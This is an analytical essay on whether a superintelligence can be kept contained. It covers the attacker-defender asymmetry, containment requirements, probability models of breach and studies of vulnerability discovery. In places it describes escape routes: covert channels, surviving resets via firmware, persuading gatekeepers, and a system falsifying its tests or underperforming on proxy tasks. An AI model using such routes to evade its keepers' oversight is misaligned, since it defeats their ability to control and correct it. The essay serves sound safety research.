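# The attacker-defender asymmetry and the lasting containment of superintelligence

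## Containment and the rule that the defender must close every gap

The attacker-defender asymmetry is the claim, from computer security, that a defender must close every gap in a system while an attacker needs to find only one. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply it to a machine far more capable than its keepers and conclude that nobody could contain such a machine for long. Whether that follows depends on what containment requires and on exactly what the security rule means.

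A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task, including finding security flaws. Containment means keeping a system from affecting the world except through channels its keepers have approved. The container is all the hardware, software, rooms, procedures and people used to contain the system.

Suppose that a superintelligence runs on one computer in a locked room. The computer has an air gap, which is to say no network connection to anything outside. A keeper types a question, an answer appears on the screen as text, and the keeper reads it. That text is the only approved way out. If the system finds a means of sending radio signals, or of copying itself onto a drive that a technician carries in and out, containment has failed. If the keeper reads a harmful answer and acts on it, containment has in the strict sense held, since the influence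 went through the approved channel. (This is one reason why the choice of channel matters so much.)

The attack surface of a system is all the points at which an adversary can act on it. Unlike most adversaries, a contained superintelligence starts inside the system and works outward. For the computer in the locked room, the attack surface includes the program that receives the typed question, the program that draws letters on the screen, the operating system under both, the processor and memory chips, the drives that bring software updates, and the keepers themselves. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an adversary make a system do what its designers meant to rule out, unlike a mere bug such as a misspelled menu. For example, the display program has a vulnerability if a certain odd string of characters causes it to run part of the string as a command.

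### What a container has to do

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) sets out what is needed to contain artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system at least as capable as a person across the board. Developers learn what a system can do and what its goals are mainly by testing it. Babcock and his colleagues worry that if the system is clever enough to find new vulnerabilities, the tests that would show whether testing is safe may themselves be unsafe.

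A system could break out of containment without any malice. In one illustration, a system learns to play Super Mario Brothers, and its only objective is a high score. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them skip levels and even run their own code, which makes it possible to set the score to 2³¹ − 1, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. A capable system would have reason to look for the same bugs. It might then look for bugs in the software that runs the game, because a score kept in a larger field could go higher. If it exploited those too, it would be running code directly on a server, having left two restricted environments and collected an enormous reward each time.

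Babcock and his co-authors use "container" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean an addition to the software on which the AI runs. They treat people and policies separately. They list six things a container should do.

- It should prevent unintended input and output. Blocking the internet is the obvious part. The container must also stop the system from reading deleted files in a disk's free space, from storing information that survives from one test to the next, and from using covert channels, which are paths that carry information although nobody designed them to.
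- It should protect logs and debugging information, so that a programmer who inspects the system sees the computation that took place and not a picture the system has chosen to present.
- It should support reliable checks, including tripwires that shut the system down when it strays into places where it has no business. The system must be unable to remove the tripwires or to study them in detail.
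- It should make runs reproducible. Given the same inputs and the same random seed, the system should behave identically, so that developers can replay a suspicious episode with more instruments attached.
- It should allow a secure reset, which returns the hardware to a clean state after each test. A system that could rewrite firmware (the low-level software stored inside devices) might survive the reset.
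- It should isolate tests from each other, so that two experiments on the same hardware cannot exchange messages.

The locked room in the running example partly achieves the first of these but does little for the others. Babcock and colleagues likewise conclude that air gaps in general reduce the number of channels by removing the network, but leave the test data and test hardware unprotected. Developers may also weaken an air gap over time by creating their own connections to get around a technical problem. When the paper appeared, no available software met all six requirements, but Babcock and colleagues believed that one could build a secure container from existing techniques and a small number of new components. Because the container is meant for testing systems of unknown ability, they required it to stay secure even if a system turned out to be much more intelligent than anyone had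 expected.

The keepers are harder to secure, because no software update can fix their weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues cite role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played an AI and persuaded people playing its gatekeepers to let it out, even though they would lose money by doing so. Others later repeated the result. Because these were games between humans, they can't be used to estimate how often real keepers would give in to a real machine. Babcock and colleagues draw the lesson that past some level of intelligence, an untrusted system should not hold two-way conversations at all, and that past a higher level, even its log files need careful handling.

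One answer is to restrict the system's output. The keepers in the locked room could accept only replies to a few multiple-choice questions, so that the system never writes a sentence. Babcock and colleagues call this "heavy" containment because it severely reduces the system's usefulness. "Medium" measures noticeably slow the system or its development, while "light" ones, such as an off-switch within easy reach, have almost no effect on either. The researchers thought light measures were enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for systems with a demonstrated ability to improve themselves.

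### Where the rule comes from

A container of this kind has to meet all its requirements at once, and each requirement depends on many programs, devices and habits. The security rule therefore applies to it. If the failure of any one part of a system gives the attacker what he wants, the defender succeeds only if every part holds.

The most famous expression of this idea comes from the Irish Republican Army (IRA). On 12 October 1984 the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton during the Conservative Party conference, targeting the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. The explosion killed five people and injured over 30, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, but Thatcher survived. In its statement claiming the attack, reproduced in Mac Eoin's *IRA bombs British Cabinet in Brighton*, the IRA told her that "we only have to be lucky once" and that "you will have to be lucky always".

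The Brighton threat concerns repeated attempts over time. Each attempt may be unlikely to succeed, but the attacker can keep trying, and the target has to survive every attempt. The version used in computer security usually concerns many points at a single time. A network has thousands of places where an intruder might get in, and the intruder needs only one. Security engineers could easily have arrived at this version independently. In both versions, a single failure is enough to defeat the defender. Both would apply to a contained superintelligence, since its container has many parts and has to hold day after day.

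Libicki, Ablon and Webb (2015) describe the computer-security version of this problem in *The Defender's Dilemma*, a study for the American research organization RAND. They write that an intruder who breaks into a carefully defended network often does so through a path that the people responsible for closing such paths have overlooked. Defenders seldom leave a known hole open for long, so successful attacks tend to come through holes they did not know about or were not watching.

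Libicki and colleagues also interviewed 18 chief information security officers, the executives responsible for an organization's digital defenses. Almost all of them thought that attackers had the advantage and would keep it. One expected improvement within two years and another within five. The interviews are evidence of how widely defenders share this pessimism, but of little else, because the researchers found the officers through informal networks and say the sample cannot support statistical conclusions. Libicki and colleagues were somewhat more hopeful than the officers. They expected better software and security products to make attacks harder and more expensive, which would leave the problem unsolved but more manageable.

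### The arithmetic

Libicki and colleagues also explain why large systems are so exposed. If enough of an organization's machines connect to the outside world, an attacker will probably take over at least one, even though the chance for any particular machine is low. Their model of what cyberattacks cost an organization therefore starts by calculating the odds that every computer and smart device repels the attacker, given how many there are and how good their software is.

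The general form takes only a few lines. Let a system have *m* parts, all of which must hold, and let each part fail with probability *q*. "Fail" here means that the part has a gap and that the attacker finds it and can use it within the period in question. (Some vulnerabilities are useless to an attacker because no route through the program leads to them, so merely having a flaw does not count.) Each part holds with probability 1 − *q*. If the parts fail independently of one another, the probability that all of them hold is 1 − *q* multiplied by itself *m* times, or (1 − *q*)^*m*. The probability that at least one fails is what remains:

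P(breach) = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

Suppose the container around the question-answering system has 100 such parts, and each has a 1 percent chance of failing. The chance that they all hold is (0.99)^100, or about 37 percent, so the chance of a breach is about 63 percent. The container is more likely to fail than to hold, even though each part is 99 percent reliable.

| Chance that each part fails | 10 parts | 100 parts | 1,000 parts |
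|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

When the total risk is small, it is close to the number of parts, *m*, times the failure rate of each part, *q*. A defender with 100 parts who wants to hold the total risk at 1 percent must reduce each part's failure rate to about 1 in 10,000, or else use fewer parts. Libicki and colleagues include both remedies in their model, as better software and as limits on the number of connected devices, and they find that small organizations in particular benefit from a smaller attack surface. They also point out that the same arithmetic can help the defender, since a network of thousands of machines could stay free of intruders if the chance of breaching any one machine became low enough.

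The IRA's version has the same form, with *m* as the number of attempts and *q* as the chance that any one of them succeeds. If *q* stays above some fixed positive number, however small, the probability of at least one success approaches 1 as *m* grows.

The 63 percent figure assumes that any single failure is enough for a breach and that the parts fail independently, so that one part's failure does not change the chance of another's. The chance of a breach would be 1 percent, the same as for a single part, if all 100 parts always failed together, and could be as high as 100 percent if no two ever did. Where an attacker has to get through several defenses one after another, multiplying the probabilities favors the defender instead.

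### The rule in 2025

Writers on AI and cybersecurity still assert the rule. In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced AI systems will help attackers more than defenders, partly because "Attackers need just one successful exploit" while defenders must guard against every threat. (An exploit is code or a procedure that makes use of a vulnerability.) They assume this asymmetry without measuring it, and explain why AI might increase it.

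On that account, mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. An AI tool that errs now and then is still useful to an attacker, who can easily adjust a failed attack and run it again. For a defender using an equally fallible tool, a false alarm interrupts legitimate work, and a single missed attack can undo the whole defense. Defenders also need time to test a patch, resolve conflicts with other software and install it everywhere. Guo and colleagues cite an average of 471 days for hospital systems to deploy a fix. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published patch and target machines that do not yet have it. Finally, attackers care most about scale, which automation provides, because an attack that fails against one target may work against the next. Defenders need reliability, which the AI models of the time did not offer.

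Guo and colleagues limit the forecast to the short term, without saying how many years that covers. They think the balance may later shift toward defenders, as AI helps them find and repair vulnerabilities systematically and build software with mathematical guarantees.

The first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., October 2025) states the rule more cautiously. Dozens of researchers prepared the report, with advice from a panel representing 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear how AI will change the offense-defense balance, which measures how much an attacker must invest, relative to the defender, to reach a given chance of success. They write that an attacker needs one critical flaw to be able to do damage, while a defender must find and patch all flaws to guarantee security. This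 wording sets a higher bar for the defender, who must achieve a guarantee, than for the attacker, who needs only the possibility of doing damage. But they also note that an attack commonly takes several steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to detect it.

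## The argument that containment cannot last, premise by premise

The argument that nobody can contain a superintelligence for long starts from the rule that a defender must close every gap. It needs several further claims, because the rule leaves open how soon an attacker will find a gap and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. Few writers set out all of these claims. The full argument has five premises.

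1. A container has many parts, and all of them must hold.
2. At any given time, at least one part has a gap.
3. A superintelligence finds and uses a gap before its keepers find and close it.
4. One use is enough, and nobody can undo it.
5. Containment has to last indefinitely.

Therefore, containment eventually fails.

Premise 1 is the security rule applied to a container. It is true only if any single failure lets the system out, and engineers can try to build containers where that isn't so. Babcock and colleagues proposed overlapping layers, so that the system cannot probe an outer layer until it has broken the inner ones. Detectors in the outer layers would let developers notice an escape in progress and shut the system down before it got further.

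Premise 2 is an empirical claim about how many flaws remain in real systems. Premise 3 describes a race, so it depends on how fast the keepers work as well as on how able the system is. (Researchers at RAND have put forward a contrary hypothesis, that some security problems have a ceiling, a limit on success that no increase in intelligence can raise.)

Premise 4 claims both that a single use of a gap breaks containment and that the break can't be undone. The first claim can be true when the second is false. If the computer in the locked room sends out one short radio signal, containment has been broken, but keepers who notice may still be able to cut the power. They probably can't shut the system down once it has copied itself onto thousands of machines around the world.

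Premise 5 is true if the plan is to keep a dangerous system locked up and working for as long as people find it useful, but not if the plan is to test the system for six months and then erase it.

### Certain, likely, or impossible to rule out

"Containment fails" is ambiguous. It could mean that the system is certain to escape if the keepers run it for long enough. It could mean that the system is likely to escape within some particular period, such as the years the keepers plan to run it. Or it could mean only that nobody can be justifiably confident that the system won't escape, which could be true even if the container is perfectly secure.

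Certain escape is the hardest of these to establish. If premises 2 and 3 held without exception, so that there was always a usable gap and the superintelligence always found it before the defenders did, escape would come soon and premise 5 would hardly matter. If the claim is only that each year brings some chance of escape, premise 5 is essential to the argument.

Even over an unlimited future, though, small yearly chances do not always accumulate to certainty. Let *h*ₙ be the chance that the system escapes in year *n*, given that it has not escaped before. The chance that the container holds for *N* years is

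P(no escape in *N* years) = (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*_*N*)

As long as escape is not certain in any single year, this product shrinks to zero only if the sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ + *h*₃ + … grows without limit. Three hypothetical containers each have a 1 percent chance of failing in their first year.

| Chance of escape in year *n* | Holds for 10 years | Holds for 100 years | Holds forever |
|---|---|---|---|
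| 1% every year | 90% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% divided by *n* | 97% | 95% | 0% |
| 1% at first, halving every year | 98% | 98% | 98% |

If the risk halves every year, the container will probably never fail. If the risk is 1 percent divided by the number of the year, escape is mathematically certain, but its probability takes about 10³⁰ years to reach one half. The claim that matters to people who worry about containment is closer to the top row, where the risk stays constant. The risk might stay constant if every repair introduced new flaws, or if the system kept getting better at finding the old ones. It would fall if the keepers removed flaws faster than they added them and the system's abilities stayed fixed. So a proponent of certain escape has to show, in addition to premise 5, that the yearly risk does not fall quickly.

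The conclusion that escape is likely requires premises 1 to 4 to be probably true over a stated period, and at least a rough estimate of the annual chance of escape. It does not require premise 5. The cumulative chance of escape reaches 50 percent after 69 years if the annual chance is 1 percent, and in less than seven years if it is 10 percent.

The conclusion that nobody can be justifiably confident holds even if premises 2 and 3 are false, as long as the keepers cannot show that they are false. Even if no gap is left, the keepers' confidence is unjustified if they have no good way to know this. Premise 1 makes their task harder, since there are many parts to check. Premise 4 explains why a mistake would be so serious, and premise 5, where it applies, means that their confidence has to cover decades of changes they cannot foresee. This version of the argument is by far the easiest to defend,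 but it is easy to slide from it to the strongest version by arguing that a container has no guarantee and then speaking as if escape were only a matter of time.

### Why the system might find the gap first

The difficulty of making software do what its developers intend offers partial support for premise 2. Araoz, who created a widely used library of code for smart contracts (programs that hold and move cryptocurrency), gives several examples in *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security*. In 2016 an attacker took about $50 million from an investment fund called The DAO. Its developers had meant to let investors withdraw their shares, but did not realize that a single transaction could trigger the withdrawal many times. In 2017 a user of the Parity wallet used a function intended only for internal use to become the owner of a shared piece of code. He then destroyed the code, apparently by accident,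 which froze more than $150 million. Araoz stresses that neither team was careless. The cases are good evidence that competent people overlook serious flaws in new kinds of software, but not that every program always has a serious flaw remaining.

The software that containment would rely on has a similar record. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) searched a public database of known vulnerabilities for the main products that isolate one program from the rest of a computer. Every major product they looked at had had a critical vulnerability discovered within the previous two years, and the rate of new discoveries suggested that many more remained. They thought it was probably feasible to find and fix all the flaws that are easy enough for a human to find, but they worried about the rest. They saw no reason to think that any of these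 products could withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence, or ever would.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* explains why rare flaws matter so much against such an opponent. Coral, a security professional, describes a hypothetical program that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time, so there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. That is only about one in 10²³⁰⁰, and a program receiving a billion random inputs a second would not hit one before the end of the universe. But an adversary who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly.

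A part's record in ordinary use is a poor guide to how it will perform under attack. Coral's explanation is that an attacker selects for the rare failures, which would otherwise happen only by accident. But Coral adds that if a system has no bad inputs at all, it makes no difference whether the defender has an IQ of 140 and the attacker 160. Intelligence helps an attacker find flaws that exist, so premise 3 depends on premise 2.

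Adding more barriers may help less than it seems to. Amber suggests encrypting a file of passwords and hiding the key elsewhere on the same computer, so that an attacker has to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber wouldn't use seven keys in seven places. But an attacker who has obtained the first two has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can use it to get the other five. The code that hides the fourth key may even contain the bug that makes this possible. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that the computer can use to check a password but not to recover it. An attacker who reads the file still doesn't have what he needs to log in.

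Someone who thought secure systems were impossible would be unlikely to give this advice on how to build them. Coral is still pessimistic, saying that people with the right habits of mind sometimes fail and that people without them always fail if the system is at all complex. When the dialogue turns to AI, it recommends against building a machine that searches for ways to hurt its makers, since a design is bad if it is safe only because that search finds nothing. This is a strong reason not to rely on containment alone, but it does not give a rate at which containers fail.

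### How much the proponents claim

Some writers do claim that escape is certain, or nearly so. Babcock and colleagues cite the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who wrote that "intelligence is inherently impossible to control", and the writer Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement impractical in the long run. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collects many such statements, including one that describes superhuman intelligences as "by definition capable of escaping any artificial constraints created by human designers". If that is true by definition, the five premises are unnecessary, but it remains an open question whether people could build a machine that meets the definition. Yampolskiy complains that both the writers he quotes and the optimists offer no proofs and little rigor.

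His own position is harder to place. He writes that capability control, the family of methods that includes containment, is by general agreement "at best" temporary, and refers to earlier literature for this without arguing it. What he tries to prove is broader, namely that people cannot have both complete control of an AI and complete safety. One of his proofs imagines an AI that must follow every order literally, and gives it the order "Disobey!" Whether it obeys or not, it has failed to follow an order. The paradox is sound as far as it goes, but a system that fails to carry out a contradictory order has not thereby left its container. (He also appeals to Rice's theorem, which limits what any program can determine about programs in general.)

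Yampolskiy concludes from this that people can hope for safer AI but not for AI that is 100 percent safe. Taken alone, that is a version of the weakest conclusion. He reaches a stronger one by adding that where extinction is possible, "there is no such thing as partial safety". This seems wrong as a general claim, because a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is much better than a one-in-two chance. It becomes more plausible if the risk recurs every year forever without shrinking, because then both risks eventually lead to extinction and differ only in how long they take. But that assumes both premise 5 and a constant risk, and he would have to argue for each. Elsewhere in the paper, he allows that developers could trade some of a system's capability for control, and that the result could be very beneficial with only limited risk.

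The containment guidelines, which Yampolskiy co-wrote, are more hopeful than his later paper. Babcock and colleagues agree that containment is not a long-term solution, but they mean it should not have to be one. Developers would contain a system while they test it and try to give it goals that make containment unnecessary, such as a willingness to let people find and correct its bugs. That amounts to rejecting premise 5. They are nearly as worried as anyone about premise 4, and write that many predicted scenarios allow no second chance after an escape. Yet they expect computer security tools to reduce the risk substantially, and call for a design that experts could eventually be confident in after enough independent review. If that goal is achievable, even the weakest of the three conclusions is false for the container they have in mind.

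Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the most pessimistic view in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, they hold that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, which is a much stronger claim than that nobody can rule it out. Their thesis is limited to a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas site. Their argument starts from the fact that developers do not know how to give such a system goals that match human interests.

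Yudkowsky uses the comparison with computer security in the same way in an earlier essay, *AI safety mindset*. Security engineers face intelligent adversaries who look for any flaw, and designers of a smarter-than-human AI face something that may find unforeseen ways to pursue its objective. He uses the parallel to show how hard it is to design a machine that will not become an adversary in the first place. The security rule is therefore at most one part of the case for doom, and a critic can dispute the other parts. Kraus (2025) takes this approach in a review of the book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

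Araoz makes the weakest claim. He fears that a superintelligence could kill everyone and that there may not be time to learn from mistakes, as engineers did with cars and spacecraft. But he says outright that he does not consider the problem impossible to solve, and he never argues that a container must fail. *Thoughts on Superintelligence Security* supports only the view that nobody should be confident.

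### What observation can show about security

A more general argument, which does not mention AI, supports the weakest conclusion. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that a break-in shows a system was insecure, but if nobody breaks in, either the system is secure or nobody has found the way in yet. Being secure means that certain things will not happen in the future, and no observation made today can establish that. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't show the password is safe.

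If the container around the question-answering system has held for ten years, that is some evidence that escape is not quick and easy, but it cannot establish that the container is secure. The system may not have found a gap yet, or it may have found one and be waiting to use it.

Herley's result is equally a problem for those who say that escape is certain. He points out that a prediction that something will happen, with no date attached, can come true but can never be proved false. "The system will eventually escape" is such a prediction, and even a container that had held for a thousand years would not refute it. In another passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky remarks that calling a safe design impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it. For containers, no one could ever observe the counterexample, because it would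 have to hold forever. Yampolskiy also quotes the engineering maxim that anything that can fail will fail, which can't be refuted either because it gives no date.

Some wording in this debate also makes claims hard to test. Herley objects to arguments that begin "given a sufficiently motivated attacker", because their proponents can always reply that past attackers were not motivated enough. "Given a sufficiently intelligent system" allows the same reply. He also warns against assuming that attackers will do whatever they can do, an assumption made in premise 3. The remedy in both cases is to state the conditions under which the claim would be false. For example, "A system that beats every human team at finding flaws will get out of this container within a year" would be false if such a system were still contained after a year.

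The result implies that precautions tend to pile up, because a new attack can justify adding one but no observation can show that an old one is unnecessary. Keepers would feel strong pressure to keep adding them, and if Coral is right about the seven keys, some of the additions would make the container worse.

### Bounded risk when failure is final

Engineers do not normally wait for proof that nothing can go wrong. In a blog post, *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims*, Schneier (2016) calls Herley's result "both true and not true". Nobody can say that a cipher is secure, only that many clever people have spent many hours failing to break it. But people can still choose between precautions by estimating what each one costs and achieves, though this often depends more on judgement than on science. In the comments, Herley largely agreed and asked for more work on when a lack of visible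 benefit should count as evidence that a precaution is wasted.

*Safety Cases* (2024) shows what such reasoning might look like for AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. For a system under restrictions, the developers first secure its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that nobody can steal them and run the model without the restrictions. A red team, which thinks like an attacker, then lists strategies the system might use to evade control and devises proxy tasks that any system able to carry out those strategies should also be able to do. The developers test the system on these tasks and argue that it will remain unable to do them throughout the period of use. Because the argument covers one system for a limited time, the developers don't need to answer premise 5 or prove that the container is perfect.

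The main question is whether this reply survives premise 4. Bounded risk is easiest to defend where people can learn from failure. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) turns this into a philosophy in which claims about security should improve through counterexamples, as scientific theories do when experiments refute them. A commenter on Schneier's post noted that aviation calls its version "regulation by gravestone". A crash is irreversible for the passengers, but the industry survives it and changes its rules. If an escaped superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the counterexample.

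Some counterexamples survive even if an escape is irreversible, because keepers can still learn from escapes by weaker systems, from red teams, and from breaches of an inner layer that the outer layers stop. Probabilities still matter too, but the acceptable probability of escape is far lower than that of, say, the theft of credit card numbers, and keepers need correspondingly better evidence that they have achieved it.

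Getting that evidence is the greater difficulty. Herley says that estimates of risk are useful when they assume realistic limits on what attackers know and can do. Defenders have long experience with human attackers but none with a superintelligence, and the red team has to think of escape strategies before an opponent that is, by definition, better at thinking of them. Schneier makes the same point about ciphers, saying that nobody knows what a smarter person who spends more hours will come up with. Babcock and colleagues add that an unsafe system would probably have a motive to falsify its tests, in which case failing a proxy task might not show that the system is incapable of it.

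So premise 4 does not defeat the engineers' reply by itself. Combined with the fact that nobody has measured the opponent's limits, it prevents them from justifying a very low risk figure for any container by testing alone, though they can still say that one container is safer than another. They would have to derive such a figure from limits that bind any adversary, however intelligent, such as the fact that a single yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information.

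## How many vulnerabilities there are and who finds them first

Premise 2 of the argument is that a container always has a gap, and premise 3 is that the superintelligence finds it before its keepers do. Both depend on how many flaws the container has, how quickly each side finds them, and how often the two sides find the same ones. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, quantified this problem in 2001.

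### Different testers find different bugs

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a large program, such as Windows 2000, with 1,000,000 bugs. A tester would run into any particular bug on average once in 1,000,000,000 hours. Paddy, who works for the IRA, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian has to stop him. He has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied governments, which together give him 10,000,000 hours of testing a year.

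Suppose that each bug turns up at random, on average once in *T* hours of testing. The chance that it stays hidden for *t* hours is e^(−*t*/*T*), the same formula that gives the chance that a radioactive atom has not yet decayed. If there are *N* bugs, a tester who works for *t* hours can expect to find

finds = *N*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))

In one year Paddy expects to find one bug. Brian expects to find 1,000,000 × (1 − e^(−0.01)), or about 10,000. That is about 1 percent of the total, so Brian has about a 1 percent chance of finding Paddy's bug.

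Anderson printed 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but these figures do not follow from his inputs. They would be about right if Brian had 100,000,000 hours a year. The error makes Anderson's point look weaker than it is. Brian does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy, yet any bug Paddy finds is still 99 percent likely to be new to Brian. Brian would need 4.6 billion hours of testing, or 460 years at his present rate, to reduce that likelihood to 1 percent.

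Paddy, the attacker, wins without being cleverer than Brian, the defender, because there are far more bugs than anyone can find and different testers find different ones. Anderson comments that "Paddy has thermodynamics on his side" and concludes that even a moderately well-funded attacker can break anything large and complex.

He considers three ways out. If only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs 100 times as many hours, but he can recruit volunteers or trade with other attackers, and his side will still have done only a hundredth of Brian's work. A single repair might also remove many bugs at once. If half of the dangerous ones are stack overflows, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, a better compiler (the tool that translates source code into machine instructions) might eliminate them all.

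The most promising of the three for containment is to shrink the trusted computing base, the parts of a system that must work correctly for its security to hold. If it is small enough, defenders can find all the bugs in it. Engineers understood this by the early 1970s, but Anderson doubted that a minimal base would reach the market soon, because it would make applications harder to write and software companies compete to attract application developers. This objection applies less to the keepers of a superintelligence, who are not selling an operating system.

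But a small base is not enough by itself. Suppose it has 100 bugs, each as obscure as before. Paddy would take about 10,000 years to find his first one. But *T* depends on who is searching. If a superintelligence needs 1,000 hours to find a typical bug where Paddy needs a billion, it will find about 63 of the 100 in its first 1,000 hours. The keepers would have to remove all or nearly all of the bugs before the system started looking.

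### When more searching helps the defender

Brian's problem is partly that he has covered so little of the ground. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens when both sides search much more. They count the zero-days that an attacker acquires, meaning vulnerabilities that the attacker has found and the defender has not. Let *N* be the number of vulnerabilities, *A* the attacker's effort and *D* the defender's, in units such that one unit of effort yields one expected find. Then

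expected zero-days = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first factor is the number of vulnerabilities the attacker finds, which can't exceed the number that exist. The rest of the formula is the share of vulnerabilities the defender has missed. The model assumes that what one side finds is unrelated to what the other finds, that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime, and that each side finds them at a steady rate until none are left.

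If there are ten vulnerabilities and each side spends one unit of effort searching for them, the attacker expects 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 zero-days. At five units each, this rises to 5 × 5/10 = 2.5. At nine it falls back to 9 × 1/10 = 0.9, and at ten it is zero. More searching by both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a border wall. A wall that covers half the border is worth much less than half as much as a complete one, because the attacker can go round it.

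Anderson's formula gives a similar pattern. If both sides search for *t* hours, the expected number of zero-days is *N*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*))e^(−*t*/*T*), which peaks at a quarter of all the bugs and then declines. It never reaches zero, because the last bugs take so long to find. With Anderson's million bugs, each side would have to search for almost 14 billion hours before the attacker's expected number of zero-days fell below one.

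Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are sufficient for this pattern, in war as well as in computing.

- If the defender fully covers a point, an attack there achieves almost nothing. In software, this means that a vulnerability is of no use to the attacker once the defender has found and repaired it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point. This is saturation.
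- At some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have a real advantage at one point or more.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and has a real effect if it succeeds anywhere.

The last condition is close to the security rule. An attacker who needs only one gap can still lose if the defender can reach saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship can do this against missiles. Interceptors sometimes miss, so if both sides fire twice as many missiles, twice as many get through. If the defender tried to block every path with interceptors, they would collide with each other.

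### An attacker that finds everything

The assumption of equal effort poorly describes a contest with a superintelligence. If the attacker instead finds every vulnerability, so that *A* = *N*, the formula reduces to *N* − *D*, the number of vulnerabilities the defender has not found.

| Vulnerabilities the defender finds, out of 10 | Zero-days if the attacker finds 1 | Zero-days if the attacker finds all 10 |
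|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

A defender who has found nine of the ten is fairly safe from the weak attacker, who has only a 10 percent chance of knowing the remaining one. The strong attacker certainly knows it, so the defender must find all ten to be safe from that attacker. Looking in the right places first doesn't help until the defender has found them all.

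The defender may also be unable to find every vulnerability, however large its budget. Suppose that only the attacker can recognize *U* of the *N* vulnerabilities. The defender can then find at most *N* − *U*, so an attacker that finds everything always has at least *U* that the defender has missed. Even one such vulnerability makes saturation impossible.

Experiments with AI models show that a weaker searcher can examine flawed code and miss the flaw. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested other models on six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with a strong record of finding vulnerabilities. The models were given the file that contained each flaw. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 one, and Kimi K2 none. Since the models already had the right file, the difficulty lay in working out what was wrong with the code. The paper cautions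 that the public evidence does not separate Mythos's ability from the effects of how its users set it up or how long they let it search.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), seven models with equal budgets searched for bugs in 12 parts of Windows. The best model found 116 unique bugs and the next best found 56. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, found between 13 and 19 each, and the weakest model found four. Across all 84 runs, the number of functions a model inspected had practically no correlation with the number of bugs it found. So a container's keepers could not conclude that they had found its flaws just because they had read every line of its code.

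Several weak searchers can make up for some of the difference, because one often finds flaws that another misses. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten non-frontier models on 95 vulnerabilities that AI systems had already discovered. No model found more than 65 in four attempts, but together they found at least 84.

People eventually understood all these flaws, or the flaws would not be in a benchmark. The experiments therefore can't show whether there are flaws that humans could never recognize, but they do show that *U* depends on the defender's tools. If keepers had a searcher as good as the system they are containing, and could trust it to report everything it found, they would have no such blind spot.

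### How often two searchers find the same flaw

If an attacker finds only some of the flaws, searching for them helps the defender more when both sides tend to find the same ones. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that they seldom do, and that defensive searching therefore does little to reduce an attacker's supply of zero-days. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND published a study of rediscovery, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered it the most sophisticated analysis to date, and wrote that it supported Rescorla's claim but did not settle the matter.

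That was before AI models could do much of the searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested in 2019 that highly optimized tools might overlap more in the flaws they find than humans, who work in their own ways, and that this would favor the defender. There is now some evidence of such overlap. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), six AI systems looked for 132 flaws in business logic, the rules a program is supposed to enforce (for example, that a voucher can be used only once). The systems found 63 of the flaws between them, and 43 of those were found by more than one system.

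Software maintainers see the same thing. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, an April 2026 report, describes projects that receive reports of the same flaw from different people several days running. Willy Tarreau, who maintains the networking program HAProxy, said projects were giving up embargoes, the periods when they keep a reported flaw secret while they fix it. He sees no point in hiding a flaw that another user of the same tool may publish the next day.

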